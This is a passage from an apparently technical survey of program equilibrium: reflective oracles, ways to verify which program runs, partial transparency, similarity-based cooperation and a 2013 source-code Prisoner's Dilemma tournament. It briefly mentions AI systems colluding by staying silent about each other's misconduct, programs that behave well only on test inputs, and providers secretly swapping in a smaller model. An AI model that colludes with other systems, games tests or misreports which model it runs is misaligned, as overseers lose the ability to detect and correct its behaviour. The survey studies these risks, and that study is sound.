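Matching Pennies shows why no program can predict its opponents using a prior that covers every program. Suppose a program B could, and that B wins when the coins match. In each round, B shows the coin that the opponent is more likely to show according to this prior and the moves so far. We can then write an opponent that runs B on those moves and shows the other coin, so B mispredicts it in every round. But this opponent is also a program, so it has positive prior probability, which means B can mispredict it only a limited number of times. This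 is a contradiction, so B cannot exist.

A player with beliefs over all programs can be defined as a mathematical function, but no program can compute it. If both players are of this kind, neither is among the programs the other has beliefs about.

More powerful machines don't remove the difficulty. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers every question of a given kind, including questions that no program can answer. A player with an oracle for the halting problem could predict every ordinary program, but not, in general, another player with the same oracle. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

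### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs can toss coins, so each one has some probability of returning C. A question to the oracle names a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M returns C with a probability greater than p. If M always halts with C or D, the answer must follow these rules:

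- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, or at random with any fixed odds.

An oracle is *reflective* if its answers follow these rules for every such question, even when M consults the oracle. M can query the oracle about M, since a program can reconstruct its own text.

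Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of cooperating is above 50%, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always defect, and if it always answered no, the program would always cooperate, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer yes half the time. The program then cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly at that value. With a threshold of 70%, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time, and the program would cooperate with probability 0.7.

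Other programs leave the oracle more freedom:

| Response to "Am I more than 50% likely to cooperate?" | Consistent probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Do the opposite of the answer | 1/2 |
| Do what the answer predicts | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Cooperate whatever the answer | 1 |

The middle row shows that more than one oracle can be reflective, because a prediction can make itself true.

Some programs never return an action. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a general rule for them, in which the oracle divides the probability of running forever between the actions. If a program cooperates with probability 0.3, defects with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers as if the program cooperated with probability q, for some q from 0.3 to 0.5. Every program on the list then describes a complete strategy, and nobody has to decide which programs halt.

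Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist. For a finite set of questions about programs that ask only questions from that set, and only a limited number of times, their proof turns the oracle into a game. Each question becomes a player who chooses yes or no. Choosing no earns p, and choosing yes earns the probability that the program returns C. Extra players represent repeated, independent answers to the same question. If there are n questions and no program asks more than B of them, the game needs n(2B + 1) players. By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium, and the main players' mixed strategies in it give the oracle's answers.

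### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

The connection also runs the other way. Suppose a player's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player must choose between actions a and b. The player's program constructs a test program that returns "a" with probability

(1 + payoff from a − payoff from b) / 2,

where the payoffs are averages over what the other players might do. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when a is better. The player's program asks the oracle whether the test program returns "a" more than half the time, and acts on the answer.

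In Matching Pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, let h be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1's test program then returns "heads" with probability h. If h were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads and player 2 would respond by always showing tails, so h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails and player 2 would always show heads, so h would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so h must be 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that player 1 also shows heads half the time. All the randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program contains a coin toss.

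Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any finite game, the programs' probabilities of choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the programs' queries. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also corresponds to some reflective oracle.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs therefore defect, even though they can predict each other. Each compares its two actions while holding the other's behaviour fixed, and defecting then always earns more. FairBot and the grounded program achieve cooperation because each makes its action depend on what its opponent does.

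The Battle of the Sexes has three equilibria, including one in mixed strategies, and the choice of oracle determines which of them the players reach. Canning's result depended on a similar hidden choice.

### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a large list with the property that Kalai and Lehrer needed. The list consists of all programs that may consult one particular reflective oracle, which fills in the missing probabilities for programs that don't halt.

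1. Every strategy that an ordinary program can play is on the list.
2. A Bayesian prediction that averages over the whole list can itself be made by a program on the list.
3. Every strategy on the list has a best response on the list. A program with the oracle can estimate each action's value as precisely as it likes, but it may never be able to tell that two values are equal. A single question to the oracle settles the choice. If one action is better, the answer picks it, and if they are tied, either answer is fine.

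A player who best responds to beliefs about this list therefore uses a strategy on the list, so the opponent's prior assigns positive probability to that strategy (a "grain of truth").

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, rework these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They acknowledge that the 2016 version did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new version applies to any infinitely repeated game with finitely many actions and computable payoffs in which the players see each other's moves. If all players are Bayesian and their priors cover the list, then for any ε > 0 their play eventually comes within ε of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

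In rock, paper, scissors, someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock would sensibly choose paper instead of the equilibrium strategy of randomising evenly. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to begin with an equilibrium strategy, but their theorem implies that such players approach one.

This seems to conflict with earlier proofs that learning must fail. Nachbar showed that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once: the players learn to predict each other, each has a nearly best response in the class, simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, keep it in the class, and every randomising strategy has a non-randomising counterpart in the class. The counterpart must always choose actions that the randomising strategy plays with at least some fixed probability. The list of programs with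 a reflective oracle fails this last condition, because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program t is likely to do and then does the opposite. Every non-randomising program on the list has some number t, so in round t it chooses an action that this strategy never plays there, and it cannot be the strategy's counterpart.

Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. The payoffs include small random amounts that can be any real number. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and the random amounts almost always break such a tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their games have computable payoffs, without arbitrary random amounts, and because the oracle can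 adjust the missing probabilities until the two choices are exactly tied. Their theorem is consistent with Foster and Young's, but it leaves out the kind of uncertainty about payoffs that makes learning fail.

### When the players don't know the game

Players may have to learn about both the game and their opponents. Bayesian players can then get stuck if they believe that experimenting is dangerous, even if their priors contain a grain of truth.

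Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players repeatedly play Matching Pennies without knowing that this is the game. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. Player 2 wins the rest but could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Each player's prior makes it very likely that any departure from the routine leads to a payoff of 0 forever, so neither departs from it and neither sees evidence against this belief.

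*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem by experimenting. The player picks a hypothesis about the game and the opponents at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, and plays the best strategy for it. After a period long enough to cover most of the discounted future, the player updates the probabilities and picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if everyone does this, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1, for every ε above 0. The full proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

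The theorem applies to any computable game that goes on forever and has finitely many players, actions and observations. The players may have opposed or shared interests, and they need not see each other's moves or even know that other players exist. But they learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has tried.

### What "limit-computable" means

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, we could write a program that computes the oracle's answer about itself and does the opposite. Here, randomizing the oracle's answers would not avoid the contradiction. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, though it never indicates how close the current guess is.

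The halting problem gives a simple example. One program can guess that another "never halts" and change its guess to "halts" if the other stops. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end, but someone who sees "never halts" after a million steps doesn't know whether it is final.

For a reflective oracle, a search produces the guesses. At stage k, the search covers only the first k questions, runs each program for only k steps and rounds each answer's probability to a multiple of 2^−k. It looks for a set of answers that passes the consistency test at this level of detail and extends the set found at the previous stage. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different earlier set. Each stage has finitely many sets to try, so the early answers eventually stop changing, but there is no way to know when they have.

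The search also grows extremely fast. At stage 10, when the programs have run for only ten steps, each of ten questions has 1,025 possible answers, which makes about 10^30 combinations. The convergence theorems give no bound on the number of rounds the players need. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", but suggest that approximating it might lead to practical methods.

The theorems let an analyst of AI agents assume that several equally capable agents all reason about each other, without running into the contradiction that defeats program B. The analyst can also prove things about where the agents' learning leads. But the theorems don't provide an algorithm that an agent could run to predict its opponents, or a way to calculate what two given agents will do.

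The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is also hard to defend. In the Battle of the Sexes, players with different reflective oracles could fail to coordinate. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for players in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a related oracle for Bayesian agents who are part of the world they are predicting, and proves that it exists, but those agents must also share an oracle.

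## How players can know which program will run

A player can learn about an opponent's program by comparing its text with another program's, running it or proving theorems about it. This helps to predict the opponent's action only if the same program chooses that action. The rules of a program game ensure this, because the players submit their programs to a computer that lets each program read the other and runs both. If players keep their programs on their own machines, they need some other assurance that the program they examined is the one that will run.

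### Three conditions

The rules of a program game guarantee three things:

- The text that a player shows is the text that runs.
- The player cannot replace that text once the other program has read it.
- The other program can read the text.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if any one of these is missing, even when the other two hold.

If players can show one text and run another, player 1 can show MIRROR and run "always D". Player 2's MIRROR finds a match and cooperates, so player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0. Whatever program player 2 submits, player 1 can show the text that gets the best response and then defect. Player 2 can do the same, so both defect and get 1.

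Wärneryd raises this problem for people, who would have a reason to lie about their strategies. A visible sign of a cooperative disposition is no more reliable if others can imitate it. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector who grew one would do better than all of them.

Suppose the text is genuine but its owner can still change it. Player 1 submits MIRROR, waits until player 2's program has read it and chosen C, and then substitutes "always D". The payoffs are again 3 and 0. Inspecting player 1's machine before the game would not have helped, because it still contained MIRROR then.

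Finally, suppose both texts are genuine and permanent, but player 2's program cannot read player 1's. Player 2's program then does the same thing whatever player 1 submits, so player 1 does best by defecting. Player 2 expects this and defects too. This happens even though player 1's program can read player 2's. Player 1 could submit a program that rewards cooperation, but player 2's program cannot check for this, and "always D" earns player 1 more.

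### Computers that run the programs

Tennenholtz meets all three conditions with a single computer that reads, compares and runs every player's program. In his language, the name P1 refers to the same file that the computer executes for player 1, so player 1 cannot show one program and run another. The players have to trust whoever operates the computer.

Tennenholtz points out that this computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions. For example, it may determine that a programmer will open some disk space to public use, but someone still has to open it. So the players also need a guarantee that nobody can ignore their own program's output. An auction site that bids on a user's behalf provides this guarantee, because it both runs the bidding program and records the bids.

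A *smart contract* removes the need to trust a single operator. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep copies of. These computers all run the program and compare results, so one dishonest operator cannot misreport what the program did. Anyone can read the code, and normally nobody can change it.

Permanent code can still behave in new ways if it fetches instructions from elsewhere. Some smart contracts have a short fixed part that passes every request to a second contract, which the owner can replace. If two players use the same fixed part, a program that compares only the fixed parts will find a match even if the second contracts differ. The comparison has to include all the code the contract can call.

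A smart contract also controls only what is on the ledger. It can pay out a deposit, but it cannot open disk space, and it needs an outside report of whether a player has done so. Running a large AI model this way takes a great deal of computing power because every computer repeats the calculation. Developers can instead run the model elsewhere and use the blockchain to check the results. Virani (2026), in *AZR*, proposes such a scheme, with the amount of checking depending on the risk.

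*Trusted hardware* lets a player run the program on a separate machine. The processor loads the program into a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It then computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. The opponent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the fingerprint of the text the player has shown.

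An attestation certifies only that a genuine chip loaded a particular text, so Player 1 could run an attested copy of MIRROR, discard the C that it returns, and defect. To prevent this, the chip can sign the action as well, and the base game can accept only signed actions. The players still have to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the secret key can sign statements about programs that never ran.

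### Proving that a program produced an output

Cryptographic proofs let the opponent check a program's output by calculation instead of trusting the hardware. The player first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the program without revealing it. After running the program, the player supplies the output and a proof that the committed program produces it from a given input. Many of these systems use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

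Much recent work applies such proofs to language models, whose programs consist mainly of billions of numerical weights. Customers cannot see which model a provider runs, and *zkGPT* notes that the provider may save money by substituting a smaller one.

A proof of this kind applies only to a particular input. Suppose player 1 has committed to MIRROR and player 2 submits MIRROR too. Player 1 can run MIRROR on the text of "always D", get D, and give a valid proof that MIRROR returned D. Player 2 therefore has to check that the input in the proof was player 2's own program. Player 2 has to make the same check with attested hardware.

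These systems also can't prove what a program did until it has finished. If two programs each wait for a proof that the other has cooperated, both wait forever, just as two copiers run each other forever. DUPOC avoids this because it searches for a proof of what its opponent will do, which can exist before either program has acted.

The cost of proving has fallen quickly. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report proofs that cover a model's entire answer. *Sable* (2026) handles a much larger model and compares its speed with that of an older system, zkLLM. Converted to seconds per token (a word or part of a word), the results are:

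| System | Model | Proving time per token | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.015 to 0.024 s | No |

Sable's advantage over zkLLM comes partly from a faster graphics processor and partly from not hiding the model's weights. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify, and spreading the work over several machines raises its output to 1,855 tokens a minute.

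Lagrange Labs develops DeepProve and employs several of its authors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve on 32 processor threads and took about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens with the smallest GPT-2 model. That is 6.5 seconds per token, about 19 times the figure in the table. The comparison is unfair to DeepProve because short texts take longer per token, since proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. But it does show how much proving time depends on the conditions. GPT-2 Large, the largest of the three sizes tested, took about 526 seconds.

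The player also has to make the commitment, which in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. The commitment stays valid until the weights change. Programs such as MIRROR have only a few lines, so none of this would be a serious obstacle for them.

### Checking afterwards

A less demanding method is to record the computation and prove parts of it only when someone asks. The player computes a fingerprint of each intermediate result, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last fingerprint is its *root*. Changing any intermediate result after the player has published the root would produce a different root. The player can later reveal one result, with a few fingerprints that show it belongs to the tree.

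*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares this method with zkLLM on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters:

| | Record and sample | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the player | 5.8 ms to commit | 388 s to prove |
| Time for the checker | 12 ms | 2.4 s |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The checker sees only a sample, so an alteration elsewhere can go unnoticed. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights.

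*VeriLLM* (2025) publishes the root on a blockchain and picks the positions to check by a random draw the player cannot predict. Anyone can rerun those parts of the computation and compare the results. If the results differ, the checker can open a dispute, which a zero-knowledge proof may settle.

A check made after a one-shot game can't change the actions, so it deters cheating only if there is a penalty. A player who shows MIRROR but runs "always D" gets 3 instead of 2. If checks catch this player with probability c, the penalty must be at least 1/c to remove the gain. If c is 5%, the penalty must be at least 20, which is ten times the payoff from mutual cooperation. To enforce it, the players need a deposit, a court or reputations they could lose. Players who both run MIRROR on a shared computer need none of these, because the punishment takes place within the game.

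### Seeing only the opponent's class

All these devices are meant to let a player rely on a program's exact text. Players often know less than that, for example only that two AI models come from the same company. Wärneryd shows that a small amount of the right information can be enough.

In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players see only which of two classes the opponent's strategy belongs to, so a strategy needs just two instructions, one for each class. CD, for example, cooperates with members of class 1 and defects against members of class 2. Wärneryd first puts CD alone in class 1 and the other three strategies in class 2:

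| | CD (class 1) | CC (class 2) | DC (class 2) | DD (class 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CD** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CC** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DC** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DD** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two copies of CD are an equilibrium, because a player who switches gets at most 1. Here CD works like MIRROR, since it is the only member of its class. But cooperation does not require strategies to recognise their own copies. Wärneryd also considers a classification with CC and CD in class 1 and DC and DD in class 2. CD then cooperates with both CC and itself, and two copies of CD are still an equilibrium. CD can treat both members of class 1 alike because both cooperate with it.

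With more classes, players can reach many other outcomes. Wärneryd proves an approximate folk theorem for two-player games with finitely many actions. For any finite list of feasible payoff pairs that give each player more than their minimax value, some division into classes has equilibria with payoffs as close as one likes to every pair on the list.

For example, in the unequal agreement, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 60% of the time. To implement it, each player chooses at random among five special strategies, each alone in its class. Player 1's five strategies cooperate with all of player 2's. Each of player 2's cooperates with three of player 1's, and the pairings are arranged so that three of player 2's cooperate with each of player 1's. Neither player can therefore improve the odds by choosing a particular special strategy. The special strategies defect against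 all other strategies, which form a sixth class. The agreement gives player 1 a payoff of 1.2 and player 2 a payoff of 2.4, while a player who switches to a strategy in the sixth class gets at most 1. In general, this method only approximates an agreement, because with m special strategies every probability must be a multiple of 1/m.

### When partial knowledge is useless

The same four strategies can also be divided so that the classes do not help. If class 1 contains CD and DC, and class 2 contains CC and DD, two copies of CD still cooperate. But a player who switches to DC defects and earns 3, because the opponent still sees class 1 and cooperates. Each class again has two members, so players learn as much about each other's identity as when CC and CD shared a class, but they cannot use what they learn.

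Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. In their model, a transparency map τ assigns each program π a probability distribution τ(π), which is the opponent's belief about which program it faces. The opponent knows the exact program if τ(π) always gives π probability 1, and learns nothing if τ(π) is the same for every π.

A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, some other program (or the same one) produces the same belief in the opponent and takes that action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. ("Pure" means that the players do not choose at random.)

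To prove this, suppose a pair of programs is an equilibrium but player 1's action is not a best response to player 2's. Player 1 could switch to a program that takes a better action but looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so player 1 would gain, contradicting the assumption that the pair is an equilibrium.

In the division just described, CD and DC always take opposite actions, and so do CC and DD. Each player can therefore deviate without being detected, and the only pure equilibrium outcome is mutual defection. In both of Wärneryd's divisions, no member of class 1 defects against class 1, so a player who wants to defect against class 1 has to choose a program outside it, and the other player can see this.

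The theorem also shows the limits of testing. If a player observes an opponent's program only on certain test inputs, the opponent can write a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on others. Testing can therefore deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish the real game from a test.

### How much knowledge cooperation needs

The theorem does not determine how much cooperation to expect when players have only partial knowledge of which program will run. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with the same eight programs and payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their experiment with full transparency.

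Each program now receives a belief about its opponent and considers every opponent the belief allows. It cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with is at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. If that probability is 70%, the program cooperates when α is 0.6 and defects when α is 0.8. This makes even DUPOC exploitable, because its actual opponent may be one it would not cooperate with.

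Each player gives more weight to programs that resemble the one the opponent is running. One set of transparency maps measures resemblance by counting the programs in the library against which two programs act differently. Another counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level t is the fraction of a player's uncertainty about which program the opponent is running that the information removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so at t = 0.48 the information supplies 1.44 bits.

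Duclaux and colleagues varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution. For each combination they found all the equilibria and ran the same kind of population simulation as before. At the six higher levels of caution, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels of transparency:

| Caution α | Resemblance by behaviour | Resemblance by text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
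| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at and above each threshold, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium there, and none did just below it. For example, at α = 0.8 with resemblance by behaviour, all populations defected at t = 0.47 and all cooperated at t = 0.48. A small increase in transparency therefore has no effect over most of the range.

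Increasing transparency even reduces cooperation in a few places. With resemblance by behaviour, populations never settle in three narrow ranges of low transparency: t = 0.03 at α = 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at α = 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at α = 0.9. They cycle among four programs, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. Just above each range, cooperation falls back to zero and stays there until t reaches the threshold.

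The thresholds also depend on the assumption that certain proofs about failed searches are too long for DUPOC to find. If DUPOC can find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also exist at some low levels of transparency, with a gap between those levels and the upper range.

A larger choice of programs could matter more. The players can submit only the eight programs in the library, and all use the same level of caution. In a full programming language, a player could look for a program that closely resembles DUPOC but defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency helps in general, and they note that it changes the programs' inputs and therefore their behavior.

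They are interested in these thresholds partly because cooperation can harm others. If one AI system has to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation means both stay silent, so a designer might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Seeing only how similar the programs are

Two programs can cooperate even if the only information each has about the other is a single number that measures roughly how different they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games of this kind. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might know that they built their programs from the same code.

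In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold θ and cooperates if the reported difference is at most θ. The reported difference is |θ1 − θ2| plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose θ = 1, then |θ1 − θ2| is 0 and the reported difference is never more than 1, so both always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − x, for some x up to 1/2. This has two effects:

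- Player 1 cooperates if x plus the error is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x.
- Player 2 cooperates if x plus the error is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x.

Player 1 therefore defects with probability 2x, which raises its average payoff by 2x. Player 2 defects with probability x, which lowers player 1's average payoff by 2x. Player 1 still gets 2 and has no reason to switch. If cooperation gave the other player 3 instead of 2, lowering the threshold would reduce player 1's average payoff by x overall. Other changes to the threshold leave player 1 worse off in both cases.

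Any other shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium. At θ = 0.5, for example, each player cooperates half the time and gets 1.5. If both thresholds are 0 or less, both players always defect, which is an equilibrium too.

Oesterheld and his co-authors prove a folk theorem for these games. Given a suitable measure of difference, any strategies that give each player at least the minimax value can arise in equilibrium. The measure can be as simple as one equal to 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. It then replaces MIRROR's textual comparison, so whoever designs the measure effectively chooses the agreement.

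More natural measures of similarity allow fewer outcomes. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, never rates another program as more similar than an exact copy, and reveals little about programs that are very different. Then in games such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, where the two players' actions affect each payoff separately, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. If an agreement gave one player 4/3 and the other 7/3, the first could do better by copying the second's program. This partly solves the problem that full access to source text allows too many equilibria.

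Oesterheld and his co-authors also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which both cooperating and defecting are hard to learn. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. The two networks took turns learning to respond better to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, at least one player ended with a payoff below −5, and the average payoff was about −5.26.

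In another 28 runs, each network first trained against exact copies of itself and against random networks, learning to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random networks. In 26 of these runs, the two networks then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The initial training had already taught the networks much of the behaviour they needed, and they lost some of their cooperation while learning against each other. The experiment therefore shows that such equilibria can persist through further learning, but not that networks can reach them without such training.

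### What openness can cost

A readable program may reveal more than its author wants. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who can read a program that doesn't randomise will win every time. A program that tosses a coin after the opponent has read it is safe from this, because its text does not reveal how the coin will land.

A player can sometimes benefit from being the only readable one. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A chooses left or right, and player B then chooses the final outcome. A is cautious and picks the side with the higher guaranteed payoff. If B reveals nothing, A goes right and B gets 2, but if B truthfully commits to a particular choice on the left, A goes left and B gets 3.

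Zero-knowledge proofs can keep some information secret. In *NanoZK* (2026), the proof for each part of a model's layers is 3.2 to 3.7 kB regardless of the layer's width, so its size does not reveal the model's design. But if a program needs to read its opponent's text, a proof that hides that text will not work.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study secrets that a player would share only with an opponent who cannot misuse them. In their main example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 can launch a surprise attack on either place.

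For example, let the territory be worth 1 and let war cost each side 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 or 0.2 from a war. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.2:

- A weak country 2 accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.8.
- A strong country 2 fights, and country 1 averages 0.2.

Country 1 gets 0.74 on average, compared with 0.4 if it offers 0.6 to be sure of peace. A strong country 2 therefore ends up in a war that leaves it with 0.6 and country 1 with 0.2, although a peaceful split of 0.7 and 0.3 would be better for both.

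A strong country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover its weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 0.1 from a surprise attack that hits the weak point and loses 0.2 from one that misses. Without an inspection, country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by attacking, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it can attack without risk of missing. If the attack would do enough damage to country 2, a strong country 2 would rather keep its weak point secret and fight.

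DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that controls the player's action and the disclosure of the player's private information. Both can depend on the other players' devices. For example, country 2's device could admit inspectors only if country 1's device guarantees the agreed split and rules out an attack. If every player submits the agreed device, the devices share their information and carry out the agreement. If one player submits something else, the other devices share their information only among themselves and punish that player. The punishment may depend on keeping that player uninformed, so a device that disclosed everything unconditionally would weaken it.

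DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that, whatever each player privately knows, give them at least as much as they could expect under the punishment. This includes every efficient outcome. Earlier results without disclosure also required that no player could gain by pretending to have different information. That requirement is unnecessary here because players can withhold information but cannot disclose false information. In practice, someone has to make false disclosure impossible, as the inspectors do in the example.

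The devices in this theorem recognise each other by identity, so they are as brittle as MIRROR. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's grounded program to games with private information. Their programs respond to what the others would do and disclose. They halt even with more than two players, but the resulting equilibria are only approximate.

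## Programs written by people and language models, and agents that are trained networks

Most of the programs described so far are a few lines long, and theorists invented them to prove a point. People and language models have also written programs for such games without knowing which programs theirs would face.

### A tournament with visible source code

Howard imagined a tournament of programs that read each other, and members of LessWrong, a web forum, held one in 2013. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, each of which played every other entry once.

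Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. A program received its opponent's source text and had ten seconds to return C or D. If it crashed, ran out of time or returned anything else, it was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. For example, if one program defected and the other timed out, the defector got 1 and the other got 0.

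Entrants could discuss strategies beforehand but could not copy each other's code. No program played against its own copy either, so MIRROR would have had no opponent to cooperate with.

The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time, and the next two tossed a fair coin. This was partly luck. A commenter reran the whole tournament 100 times, and Quinn's program came first on average:

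| Entrant | Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defects 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Tosses a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tosses a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Copies a simulated opponent if it passes an extra test | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Copies a simulated opponent unless its text changes length | 34 | 34.37 |
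| Quinn | Cooperates with "always C", otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three entrants | "Always C" | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 each |

In the original run, the scores of the three identical programs differed by up to four points, more than the gap between first and third place.

Choosing at random does not work well against a simulator. A program that runs Sy's once and copies the result cooperates with it 20% of the time, so Sy's program averages 1.2 in that match. Sy's program did well because many entrants cooperated with almost anyone. In the original run, selbram's program defected in every match, so its 34 points mean that seven of its twenty opponents cooperated with it. Another commenter worked out that five of those seven would also have cooperated with a program that always defects.

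Some of the more ambitious programs failed because of bugs or time limits. One entrant adapted PrudentBot, but the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. Another entrant removed most of a program because of bugs, and the rest ran out of time against Quinn's program. The last-placed program searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine" and "eval", so it cooperated with "always D", which contains none of them.

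Quinn's nine-second delay was deliberate. An opponent that ran the program twice would exceed its ten-second limit and get 0 instead of 1, while Quinn got 1 either way. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself have no reason to lower a rival's score, but here they had some reason to, because only the top scorer won the prize of half a bitcoin.

On average, the entrants earned 1.47 points per match, slightly less than each of two players choosing by coin toss would earn. This doesn't contradict the theory of program equilibrium, because the entrants had to guess what the others would submit, and several expected more sophisticated opponents than they met. One program, for example, cooperated with "always C" so that programs that test for this would cooperate with it. Three entrants had submitted "always C", and the program earned less against them than it would have by defecting.

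### Can language models read strategies?

Several entrants blamed a lack of time or Scheme experience. Language models can write a program in seconds, so researchers can now run such games many times. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can read a program's text and predict what it will do.

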